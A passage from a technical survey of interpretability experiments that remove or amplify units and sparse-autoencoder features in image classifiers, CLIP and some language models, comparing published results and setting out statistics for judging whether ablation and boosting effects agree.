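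They then set units to zero one at a time and recorded the rise in loss on test images. They tested a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer CNN for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. If selective units mattered most, units would rank in a similar order by selectivity and by rise in loss. The rank correlation was only 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Selective channels were not especially important in the ImageNet network either. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network and that studying them might mislead researchers.

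Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, also removed units one at a time, but recorded accuracy for each class. They used the CNNs AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of scene photos in 365 classes. Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

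The two studies are compatible. Like Morcos and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues found that removing selective units did less damage to overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class. That class is not always the one that activates the unit most strongly, so the class a unit responds to most is an imperfect guide to its role.

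For each unit they deleted, Zhou and colleagues reported the largest drop among hundreds of classes, so some of each drop could be noise. As a control, they replaced the layer's units with an equal number of random mixtures of those units, deleted one mixture at a time, and undid the mixing before the next layer. The worst-hit class lost less when they deleted a mixture than when they deleted a real unit. Noise would affect both kinds of deletion, so it can't explain the difference.

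They also removed units greedily. On average, removing the five most damaging units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets of units made a negligible difference, but those sets did not match the chosen ones in activity, so this comparison is weaker than one with matched controls.

### Mixing layers can reverse a correlation

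Amjad and colleagues found another reason for the weak results. Selectivity tends to increase with depth, while the damage from removing a unit tends to decrease. Suppose two early units have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2 and cause damage of 5 and 6, and two late units have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7 and cause damage of 1 and 2. Within each layer, the more selective unit matters more, but across all four units the rank correlation between selectivity and damage is −0.6, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

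Amjad and colleagues trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, making 35 to 50 copies of each design. They ranked the units by selectivity and by mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. Then they removed more and more units, starting from the top or the bottom of each ranking. In digit networks, removing the least informative units from the whole network did more damage than removing units at random, because most of those units were in the first layer and the second layer depended on them. When they ranked and removed units within one layer at a time, the more informative and selective units generally mattered more.

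This explains only part of what Morcos and colleagues saw, because they still found no positive relationship in their CNNs when they calculated correlations within each layer. Batch normalization may account for some of the remaining difference. Their CNNs used it, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks that did. Zhou and colleagues also found that adding batch normalization to AlexNet reduced the damage that removing a single unit did to the worst-affected class.

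### Changing selectivity during training

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that removal could not settle whether networks benefit from selectivity. It shows only what happens to a network that learned to work with the unit in place. Nearly all earlier studies of the question had relied on single removals, as *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) points out. Leavitt and Morcos instead made selectivity part of the training objective:

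loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity)

A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 copies of each network for every setting.

In ResNet-18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting, and the largest setting reduced it to about 25%. In a smaller ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, penalizing selectivity could cut it by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by about 2 points.

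The networks could have kept the same selectivity but spread it over combinations of units, where the penalty would not affect it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combination with the highest selectivity, and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes later experiments in which reducing selectivity made networks more robust to natural corruptions of the images, while increasing it made them more robust to adversarial attacks.

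Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. Their conclusion is about whole networks, so it doesn't contradict the class-level results of Zhou and colleagues. A network that has learned to use a bed detector fails to recognize bedrooms when the detector is removed, even though a network trained without one may recognize them well.

### Small sets that carry a class

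Bau and colleagues extended the test from single units to sets of units. They used training photos to rank the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt performance on a class. They then removed sets of units and measured the effect on separate photos, so that chance results in the ranking would not inflate the final numbers.

The ski-resort result, in which removing 20 units reduced accuracy almost to guessing, was typical. Over all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced the network's accuracy at telling that class from the rest to an average of 53.0%. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points on average. The damage was also specific, since removing the 20 ski-resort units lowered accuracy over all scene classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Units that matched a recognizable concept, such as snow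 or trees, tended to be important to many classes, while units important to one class or none were harder to interpret.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) questions this line of work. It puts the average loss from removing a unit at about 8% even for single classes, with 50% as an extreme case, and predicts that removing all 37 airplane units from a ResNet would barely affect its ability to detect airplanes. That prediction extrapolates from the effects of single removals, which can badly underestimate the effect of removing a group. However, Bau and colleagues chose their 20 units by how much damage removing them caused, not by what they detected, so their result doesn't show what removing every airplane unit would do.

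### Information that the classifier doesn't use

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict the class from the activations of some units. High probe accuracy doesn't prove that the network uses those units, and neither does a strong response to a class. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) compared probes with removals in AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101.

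For each class, the researchers sorted the units of a layer into 16 equal groups by their selectivity for that class and their average activity. They trained a probe on each group, then set the whole group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all classes. They tested 50 classes in AlexNet and 8 in the other networks.

Probes worked best on strongly selective units, including those that respond less to the target class than to other classes. Yet removing these less responsive units from AlexNet had no effect on its recognition of the class. In all four networks, removing units that were both highly selective and highly active did the most damage. In one AlexNet layer, removing that group lowered the correct class by nearly 300 places on average in the network's ranking for photos of bookcases. For photos of juncos, a kind of bird, removing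 any one group from any layer lowered the correct class by no more than 60 places.

Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found weak effects because they grouped active and inactive selective units together. But the test itself causes part of the difference between active and inactive units. Setting a unit to zero changes a highly active unit more than a weakly active one, so removing the active unit will do more damage if both have similar weights to the later layers. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would show how much of the pattern comes from zeroing. Melander and colleagues (2026) select channels by their estimated contribution to the output instead of by selectivity or activity.

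### Removing every channel of ResNet-50

Researchers often describe a unit by looking at the few images that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested whether those images account for most of the unit's effect. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and ran the network on the ImageNet validation photos. For each photo, they combined the changes in accuracy and loss into one impact score. They then ranked the photos by how strongly they activated the channel and calculated the share of its total impact that came from the highest-ranked photos, counting helpful and harmful impacts alike.

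| Most activating photos included | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last stage | Share of impact, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 photos) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

If a channel affected all photos equally, the 10% of photos it responds to most strongly would account for 10% of its impact. First-layer channels come close to that. Last-stage channels are more specialized, but photos outside the top 10% still account for more than 60% of their impact. One last-stage channel responded most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, so a researcher who looked only at its top photos would miss the animals.

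Part of this spread could be noise. The measure ignores signs, so small, unsystematic changes on many photos add up instead of cancelling. The percentages also show how a channel's impact is distributed but not how large it is. Even so, removing a channel only on the photos that activate it most strongly will reveal an unrepresentative part of what it does, and the same would apply to boosting.

### Redundancy and group removal

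Removing units in pairs can expose redundancy that single removals miss. If D is the damage from a removal, the extra damage from removing two units together is

R = D(a and b) − D(a) − D(b)

When two units simply add to a logit, R is zero. In the backup circuit, removing either unit does nothing and removing both lowers the output by 1, so R = 1. If the output requires both units, removing either one does as much damage as removing both, and R = −1.

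Meyes and colleagues removed units, singly and in pairs, from a small network that recognized handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy and had 20 units in its first hidden layer. The effects of removing one unit varied widely. Removing unit 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing unit 6 lowered it by 1.4. Removing unit 19 lowered it by 11.6 points, mostly because the network stopped recognizing the digit 1. When the researchers removed units 12 and 19 together, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes, even though it had classified those images correctly after either single removal. They interpret such cases as redundancy.

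The interpretation is plausible, but accuracy can produce the same pattern without redundancy. Suppose the correct digit's logit leads by 3 points, and two units that carry different information each add 2 points to that lead. Removing either unit leaves a lead of 1, so the answer stays correct. Removing both puts the digit 1 point behind, so the answer changes. R is then positive when calculated from accuracy but zero when calculated from the logit margin. Experimenters who want to detect redundancy should therefore calculate R from logits.

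Removing a unit can also improve accuracy on some classes. Removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. An average over classes can therefore hide gains as well as losses.

When many units share the same information, removing them cumulatively can be more informative than removing pairs. In the third hidden layer of Amjad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, about 70 units were active. Removing them destroyed the network's ability to classify, and removing all the others had almost no effect. In the fourth layer, 100 of the highest-ranked units were enough for full performance, but the researchers had to remove about 250 to destroy it. A preservation test would find a small sufficient set in both layers, but removing that set would disable the network only in the third.

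Training can encourage such copies through dropout, a common technique that switches off a random fraction of units at each step. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network trained this way could store the same information in several units, but would need only enough copies to withstand the loss of that fraction. They trained digit networks with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout, and these lost little training accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout fraction used in training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorized random labels deteriorated much faster than networks trained on correct ones. Removing a single unit from a network trained with dropout is therefore a milder disruption than the ones it was trained to withstand.

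In group removal, replacing more units makes it harder to attribute the damage to lost information, because the remaining activations become less like those of any natural image. In the vision transformer that Pochinkov and colleagues tested, replacing 90% of the attention units left accuracy below 1% with every method they tried.

A small effect from removing a group doesn't prove redundancy either. In VGG-19, Meyes and colleagues removed groups of filters with similar weights. Increasing the group size from 10% to 25% of a layer made several layers much more sensitive to removal but hardly affected another, and they suggest that other filters duplicate what that layer represents. The removed filters could also have been inactive or irrelevant to the task. Amjad and colleagues checked for this in a network trained on pictures of clothing, where removing the 50 lowest-ranked of 100 units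 in the second hidden layer had a negligible effect. The outputs of the units in that layer varied from image to image and carried substantial information about the class, so redundancy was the better explanation.

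## How is a boosting test built, and what has it found?

Amplifying a channel has no natural end point, whereas removal is complete once the channel outputs zero everywhere. An experimenter therefore has to choose how to raise the activation and how far, and these choices can make the same channel look irrelevant or decisive.

### Three ways to raise an activation

Let a be the unit's activation at one position in its grid. Experimenters mostly use one of three operations:

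- Multiply: a becomes λa, with λ above 1.
- Add: a becomes a + s, with the same s at every position.
- Fix: a becomes q, a high value from the unit's natural range, such as its 99th percentile over many photos.

Suppose the stripes channel has a grid of four positions, and the experimenter uses λ = 2, s = 2 or q = 5.

| Photo | Normal | Multiplied | Added | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0, 0, 2, 4 | 0, 0, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 4, 6 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
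| Tabby cat | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 3, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Brown horse | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |

Multiplying a unit's activation has no effect if the activation is zero. It keeps the spatial pattern, so the positions with the strongest activation increase the most. It affects the network's response to a photo of another class only as far as the unit already responds to that photo. The test therefore measures the effect of strengthening a signal that is already there.

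Adding a fixed amount to a channel can activate a silent unit, and it raises the empty background as much as the stripes, in photos of every class. In a network whose pooled channels feed straight into the logits, adding 2 to a channel with a weight of 2.5 raises the zebra logit by 5 on every photo. The network then answers "zebra" more often but gets no better at telling zebras from horses. The effect also depends on whether the addition comes before or after the ReLU. If the ReLU's input is −3, adding 2 before it leaves the output at 0, while adding 2 after it gives 2.

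Fixing a unit at q is ablation with a high constant. It erases the unit's spatial pattern and every difference between photos, and it adds a false signal, so a change in the output mixes lost information with increased activity. If the unit already exceeds q at some positions, fixing lowers it there. Because fixing and adding also work on dormant units, scans for hidden triggers stimulate units directly.

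In vision transformers, the smooth functions that often replace ReLUs can dip slightly below zero. Doubling a negative activation pushes the unit further down.

Doubling and mean ablation change an activation by different amounts. The boost that matches mean ablation in size changes the activation a to a + (a − m), or 2a − m, where m is the unit's average. But for a stripes channel with an average of 0.3, this gives −0.3 on any photo where the channel's activation is 0, and a ReLU can't output negative values.

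### How strong should a boost be?

The basic check is to record the unit's activations on many unaltered photos and count how many boosted values fall outside that range. In the table, doubling raises the activation at the strongest zebra position to 8, above the unit's 99th percentile of 5. Multiplying by 30, the smallest factor Chouman and colleagues used on their CNN filters, would push any activation greater than one-thirtieth of the unit's natural maximum past that maximum.

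A channel's 99th percentile depends on which photos are used to compute it. If a channel responds to only one class in a thousand, it outputs zero on 99.9% of a balanced photo collection. Its 99th percentile is then zero, so fixing the channel at that value switches it off instead of boosting it. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) avoided this problem in language models by computing the 99th percentile from examples of the concept being boosted. To suppress a neuron, it set the neuron to its 1st percentile on examples of other concepts. The equivalent for boosting the stripes channel is to use its 99th percentile over zebra photos.

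*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the range as a language-model neuron's mean activation for a concept, plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations. Its method can clamp, zero or scale the activation, but only when the activation falls inside that range. The range covers almost 99% of a bell-shaped distribution, which suits the neurons in that study but suits ReLU channels less well. For example, a channel that outputs 10 on one photo in ten and 0 on the rest has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. Its upper limit over all photos would be 8.5, so its only nonzero output would count as abnormal.

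Additive boosts also need a scale, because the same s can be small for one layer and large for another. In *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system*, Lindsay and Miller (2018) multiplied their additive boosts by each layer's average activity, which in VGG-16's convolutional layers ranged from 1 in the last layer to 240 in two of the middle ones. *IDEEA* (2026), a steering method for transformers, instead scales each attention head's shift by the standard deviation of that head's activations.

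Boosting a unit to a value that is natural for it can still produce an unnatural combination of activations across the layer. An activation of 5 is normal for a stripes channel in a zebra photo, but perhaps not when every channel for legs, manes and fur is inactive. Checking units one at a time misses this, so the experimenter should also compare the boosted layer as a whole with the layer's states on real photos.

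Boosting any unit strongly may disturb the output. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) adds concept directions to the image activations of vision-language models and controls for this effect by adding random directions at the same positions. It also reports cases in models built on Qwen, a language model, where a direction could be used to read a concept from the activations, but adding it did not change the output at any strength.

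Testing several strengths shows whether a result holds at only one of them. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) describes testing strengths of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 in a vision transformer that recognizes individual gorillas. The researchers counted, for example, how often a push along the direction for sex switched the network's closest matches to gorillas of the other sex.

Even a sweep of boost factors can't remove a ceiling in the output. Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026), in *Selective Neuron Amplification*, multiplied neurons in the language model GPT-2 by 12 factors from 1.1 to 2.4. On tasks where the model gave the right answer a probability below 7%, that probability rose by an average of 27.85% relative to its starting value. On tasks where it started above 10%, the average relative gain stayed below 8%. Some of this difference arises because probabilities can't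 exceed 1. For a small boost to a logit, the relative gain in probability is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the starting probability, so moving from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5 roughly halves the gain. The observed difference is larger, so part of it probably reflects how the neurons respond.

### Zeroing and doubling the same neurons

The convention of zeroing and doubling the same neurons comes from research on language models. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that express particular facts in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored each neuron with integrated gradients, raising only that neuron from zero to its normal activation and tracking the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons that scored high across several wordings of the same fact,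 about four per fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29.03% of its original value, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%.

The increase from doubling was less predictable than the decrease from removal. Dai and colleagues selected neurons by a score, and computing it changes only one neuron at a time, so the score equals that neuron's ablation effect A on the probability, apart from the error of approximating the integral in 20 steps. They had in effect selected neurons whose removal lowers the probability, but the score contains no information about doubling. Both percentages are averages over many facts, so they don't establish that the neurons with the largest effect in one test had the largest effect in the other.

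For comparison, Dai and colleagues selected a similar number of neurons by activation alone. Zeroing these neurons lowered the probability by only 1.47%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27% instead of raising it.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) still use this convention in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*. Their method, NeuronLLM, searches for "good" neurons, which support a task, and "bad" neurons, which work against it. They silence a neuron by setting it to zero and excite it by doubling it. To improve performance, they double good neurons and silence bad ones, and to damage it they do the reverse. They tested three language models on multiple-choice versions of four language tasks, changing 100 neurons at a time. The table gives the average change in accuracy, relative to the intact model, when they changed only one kind of neuron.

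| Model | Silence good | Double bad | Double good | Silence bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | −42.1% | −44.6% | +14.3% | +10.8% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | −46.0% | −28.9% | +19.3% | +19.3% |
| LLaMA 2-13B | −22.8% | −26.0% | +7.9% | +3.7% |

Removing the good neurons has a much larger effect than doubling them, but for the bad neurons, doubling has the larger effect in all three models. In both cases, the intervention that harms the model has the larger effect, because a trained network is easier to disrupt than to improve and accuracy has a ceiling that limits gains. A comparison of removal and boosting should therefore include units that oppose the class as well as units that support it.

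Neurons chosen at random or for their high activation gave no useful control over the models. But NeuronLLM's results for combining good and bad neurons are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues tried several ratios of the two and reported the best.

### Scaling the channels of VGG-16

The most detailed boosting experiment in an image classifier came from neuroscience. When an animal attends to a feature, such as motion in one direction, neurons that respond most strongly to that feature become more active, and neurons that respond most strongly to something else become less active. Lindsay and Miller tested whether making similar changes in VGG-16 would help it find an object in a cluttered picture.

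The researchers replaced the network's 1,000-class output with 20 separate yes-or-no classifiers, for categories such as wall clock, artichoke and bathtub. They trained these classifiers on ordinary photos but tested them on harder pictures, made of either two transparently overlaid photos or four photos in a grid. Half of the pictures contained the target category, so guessing would give 50%. Without any boost, the classifiers scored 64.4% on the overlaid pictures and 55.6% on the grids, which left plenty of room for a boost to improve accuracy.

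For each channel and category, Lindsay and Miller computed a tuning value:

f = (average activation on the category − average activation on all categories) / standard deviation over all images

They then scaled the whole channel:

new activation = (1 + βf) × normal activation

The scale factor λ is 1 + βf, where β sets the overall strength. A channel that averages 5 on wall clocks and 3 overall, with a standard deviation of 4, has f = 0.5. At β = 0.75, the experimenter multiplies it by 1.375 when looking for wall clocks. At the same β, a channel with f = −0.4 gets a factor of 0.7. The experiment therefore boosted some channels and partly suppressed others, changing all the channels in a layer together.

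The researchers applied the scaling to one of the 13 convolutional layers at a time. It helped more in later layers and most in the last, where accuracy rose by 18.8 percentage points on overlaid pictures and by 22.8 on grids. These gains are best cases, because the researchers used the strength that worked best for each category and layer. In the later layers, performance peaked at around β = 0.75, which changed activations by 28.5% on average. That is far less than doubling, but more than the change of about 7% that other studies have measured in monkeys' motion-sensitive neurons when the animals pay attention.

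Scaling activity without regard to tuning did not improve performance, and reversing the signs of the tuning values made it worse, so the benefit depended on which channels were raised and which were lowered. Multiplying activity in both directions generally worked better than additive changes or boosting only the preferred channels.

### Were the tuned channels the right ones to boost?

How strongly a channel responds to a category only partly predicts its influence on recognizing that category. Lindsay and Miller also computed a gradient for each channel and category, which measures how the channel's activity should change to make the network more likely to choose that category. The average correlation between the gradients and the tuning values was only about 0.2 in early layers and rose to about 0.5 in late ones. Even in the last four convolutional layers, some channels that strongly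 preferred a category had negative gradients for it, so boosting them makes the network less likely to recognize that category.

They then repeated the boosting experiment with gradients in place of tuning values. Gradients did significantly better in layers 5 to 8 on overlaid pictures and in layers 5 to 9 on grids. Both methods reached the same peak in the last layers.

The first-order approximation explains why gradients should have an advantage. For a small β, scaling the channels changes a category's score by about

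β × Σ f × (activation × gradient)

summed over the channels. After a ReLU, activations are never negative, so a channel contributes a gain when its tuning and gradient have the same sign and a loss when they have opposite signs. Using the gradient itself in place of f makes nearly every term a gain, provided that the gradients on the test picture resemble the average ones. The comparison was therefore tilted in favour of the gradients, which Lindsay and Miller had also computed on cluttered pictures like those in the test. What the experiment adds is the size of the penalty for relying on tuning, which was clear in the middle layers and absent at the end.

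Another reason for the penalty is that the preference doesn't carry over from layer to layer. When the researchers boosted channels tuned to lines of one orientation, the channels tuned to that orientation in the next layer did not necessarily become more active. Scaling channels at all layers together was no better than scaling them at one, and a boost in an early layer could work against a boost in a later one.

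Boosting also increased false alarms, so the higher accuracy did not come from better detection alone. At moderate strengths in the last convolutional layer, the classifiers found more of the target objects and raised only a few more false alarms. At high strengths, false alarms increased until overall performance fell. In a version of the task with striped patterns, scaling channels by their preferred orientation mainly lowered the threshold for answering "yes". Scaling all channels up in one quarter of the picture and down elsewhere did more to help the network distinguish pictures with the target from pictures without it. *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance* reports that amplifying signals at an attended location improved a network's performance, but shifting or shrinking the areas of the image that units respond to did not. A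 test that boosts a "zebra" channel therefore also needs to measure how often the network reports zebras in photos without any.

The altered output layer limits how far these results apply to an ordinary classifier. *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* argues that yes-or-no classifiers constrain the features less than the original 1,000-way choice, where a boost that helps one class can also raise the scores of its rivals. The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of scaling any single channel, because Lindsay and Miller always scaled a whole layer at once.

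### Boosting sparse features in CLIP

More recent experiments on vision models often boost features instead of units. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature, which is a direction across many units. Researchers use features because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, but a result about a feature may not hold for any individual unit.

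Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many features could control CLIP's output. They fixed one feature at a time at a high value on every patch of an image, ran the remaining layers and compared the resulting image vector with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their score is high when the boost moves a lot of probability onto few words. If all the probability is split equally among n words, the score is about 1/n, so their threshold of 0.10 corresponds to roughly ten words.

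In one late layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested (11%) passed the threshold. About 100 of these moved all the probability to a single concept, as the "dragon" feature did. Across the deeper layers, typically 10 to 15% of features could steer the output, as could a similar proportion of units.

The remaining features had little effect or spread probability over many words, sometimes thousands. Joseph and colleagues suggest that these features may not influence the output much, may need to act together with other features, or may have no matching word in the vocabulary. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because the boost was so strong. They used a value of 150 because higher values changed nothing further. This shows that the response had levelled off, but the activation may still have been unnatural. The 11% is therefore the share of features that can dominate the output under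 an extreme boost, not the share that influence CLIP at their usual strength.

They also compared features with neurons. A quarter of the late layer's features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 concepts, while a quarter of its neurons gave access to about 50. The features reached more concepts because there were far more of them. If the 768 values in the layer's output are counted as its neurons, a quarter is 192 neurons, compared with roughly 12,300 features. The neurons reached more concepts per element tested, and individual neurons could match the strongest features.

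In separate experiments, Joseph and colleagues set features to zero to suppress misleading cues. When CLIP classified the gender of people in celebrity photos, removing features linked to blond hair raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 77.8% to 81.1%. The researchers chose these features based on their response to the cue, not their steerability, so the experiments don't show whether the features that steer CLIP when boosted are the ones that matter when removed.

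Boosting a feature can also make a model report something that isn't in the picture. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes how raising a "panda" feature in CLIP's image encoder led LLaVA, a language model that receives CLIP's output, to describe a panda that wasn't there. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, used this effect to test 65,536 features. They gave LLaVA a blank white image, set one feature at a time to a fixed value and asked for a one-word description. They counted a feature as steerable if the answer was closer than average to the feature's label, and as interpretable if the label matched the feature's responses better than average.

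Only 18.84% of the features were both interpretable and steerable. Another 19.87% were interpretable but not steerable, and 25.03% were steerable but not interpretable. Overall, 38.7% were interpretable and 43.9% steerable, so if the two properties were unrelated, about 17% of features would have both, which is only slightly below the actual figure. Whether a feature has a clear meaning therefore does little to predict whether boosting it will work. The labels may hide some of the relationship, because a feature with the wrong label will look unsteerable even if it controls the answer perfectly. The result also applies to LLaVA's choice of words, and a classifier using the same CLIP activations could respond differently.

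Boosting can improve ordinary classification too. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, multiplied all the features that were active on an image, added the resulting change to CLIP's image vector and restored the vector's original length. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, this raised the accuracy of one CLIP model from 63.96% to 68.08%. On a set of 200 bird species, the gain was only about 1 point. They show that, apart from reconstruction error, the method moves the vector x to

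x + α(x − b)

where b is close to the average vector over many images and α is the strength. This is the boost that matches mean ablation, applied to the whole vector at once. At α = −1 every image would become the average image, and at α = 1 its distance from the average doubles. The improvement shows that exaggerating what is distinctive about an image can help, but it doesn't identify any feature as responsible.

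To test whether boosting selected features would do better, Chatzoudis and colleagues compared each image with similar ones and amplified the features typical of those in the same class. When they used the true labels of the similar images, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 21.44 points. Most of that gain came from the labels, since steering with the same images but without sparse features raised accuracy by 20.16 points. The sparse features made more difference on the bird photos, where CLIP's own predictions replaced the true labels. Boosting them raised accuracy by 1.96 points, while steering without them lowered it by 1.11 points.

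## How should agreement between the tests be measured?

An experimenter who has removed and doubled every channel in a layer has two lists of numbers, the ablation effects A and the amplification effects B. Whether the lists are "consistent" depends on which of four things the experimenter wants to know:

- Direction: do removing and boosting a unit push the output in opposite directions? Removal changes the output by −A and doubling changes it by +B, so they do when A and B have the same sign.
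- Size: are A and B about equal?
- Ranking: do the units that matter most when removed also matter most when boosted?
- Classes: does a unit affect the same classes in both tests?

The four measures of agreement can give different answers. If B is a tenth of A for every unit, the directions and the ranking agree perfectly, but the sizes differ tenfold. If B = A − 1 for every unit, the ranking still agrees perfectly, but removing or doubling any unit with A between 0 and 1 lowers the output. The two tests must agree on all four measures only for pooled channels that feed straight into a linear output layer, so a study should report those channels separately.

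Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists when they consider two explanations of a prediction to disagree. Different top features were named by 21, a different sign by 19, and a different order among the top features by 18. 24 of the 25 thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. A and B are easier to compare because both measure the same output after activation changes of equal size.

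That advantage disappears if the two tests use different outputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises checking for this before interpreting any disagreement. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) measures a signal inside the network when it ablates illusion-sensitive channels, but measures the pixels of the generated images when it amplifies them. It found no measurable change in the pixels, which doesn't contradict an effect inside the network.

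### Why the sign has to stay

Many importance scores keep only the size of a change. Suppose the zebra logit is 8, 10 and 12 at λ = 0, 1 and 2 for one unit, and 8, 10 and 8 for another. Removing either unit lowers the logit by 2. Doubling the first unit raises it by 2, while doubling the second lowers it by 2. Both units still score 2 for removal and 2 for doubling, so the direction of the change can't be recovered from the scores.

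Adding the two effects together also hides information. *GAN Dissection* (2018), a study of image generators, compares images with a set of units switched on to images with the same units removed, and calls the average difference the units' causal effect. The equivalent in terms of λ is g(2) − g(0), which equals A + B. A total of 2 could come from A = 1 and B = 1, A = 2 and B = 0, or A = 3 and B = −1.

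Averaging over photos can hide agreement too. If A = B = 2 on half the photos and A = B = −2 on the other half, both averages are zero, although the tests agree on every photo. The experimenter should therefore average effects within each class and check whether A and B have the same sign on each photo.

### Measures and their chance levels

Sign agreement is the share of units for which A and B have the same sign. Its chance level is often above 50%. If 80% of the units have a positive A and 80% have a positive B, unrelated signs will match for 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of units. Units with effects near zero have unstable signs, so the experimenter should set a minimum effect size and report how many units fall below it.

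Spearman correlation compares rankings. If d is the difference between a unit's two ranks and n is the number of units, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A Spearman's ρ of 1 means the two tests rank the neurons in the same order, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means the order is reversed. Because ρ ignores the size of the effects, it should appear beside a direct comparison, such as a plot of each neuron's amplification effect (B) against its ablation effect (A) with the line B = A drawn in.

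Top-k overlap counts the units that rank in the top k in both tests. Two unrelated rankings of n units have k²/n of these units in common on average. For the top 50 of 512 units, that is 50²/512, or about 4.9 units. The standard deviation is about 2, so an overlap of 6 or 7 could easily arise by chance, while 11 or more would be unlikely to. Krishna and colleagues rank features by absolute value, and also define a stricter version that counts a shared feature only if its sign matches.

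In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of overlap for individual weights instead of whole units. They ranked the weights of CNNs twice, once by magnitude and once by the accuracy lost when each was set to zero. On CIFAR-10, the top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by slightly more than 25%, compared with 10% by chance. They caution that zeroing one weight in a ResNet changes accuracy by little more than noise, which makes the accuracy ranking unreliable.

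To compare classes, the experimenter measures a unit's effect on every class's logit in both tests, using the same photos, and correlates the two sets of effects. Subtracting the average change over all classes first helps, because raising every logit equally changes no probability. Accuracy is misleading here because the two tests can cause errors on different classes. Removing a stripes channel makes the network miss zebras, while boosting it may make the network call horses zebras. Melander and colleagues measured how specific ablation was in a vision transformer by plotting performance against the share of components removed, for the target class and for other classes, and comparing the areas under the two curves. An experimenter could draw the same pair of curves for boosting.

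### Six units, one wrong sign

The following invented table gives the effects of six units on the zebra logit.

| Unit | A | B | Rank by size of A | Rank by size of B | Same sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Mane | 2.4 | −1.8 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Legs | 1.7 | 1.3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Grass | 1.0 | 0.7 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Sky | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Spots | −0.2 | −0.1 | 6 | 6 | Yes |

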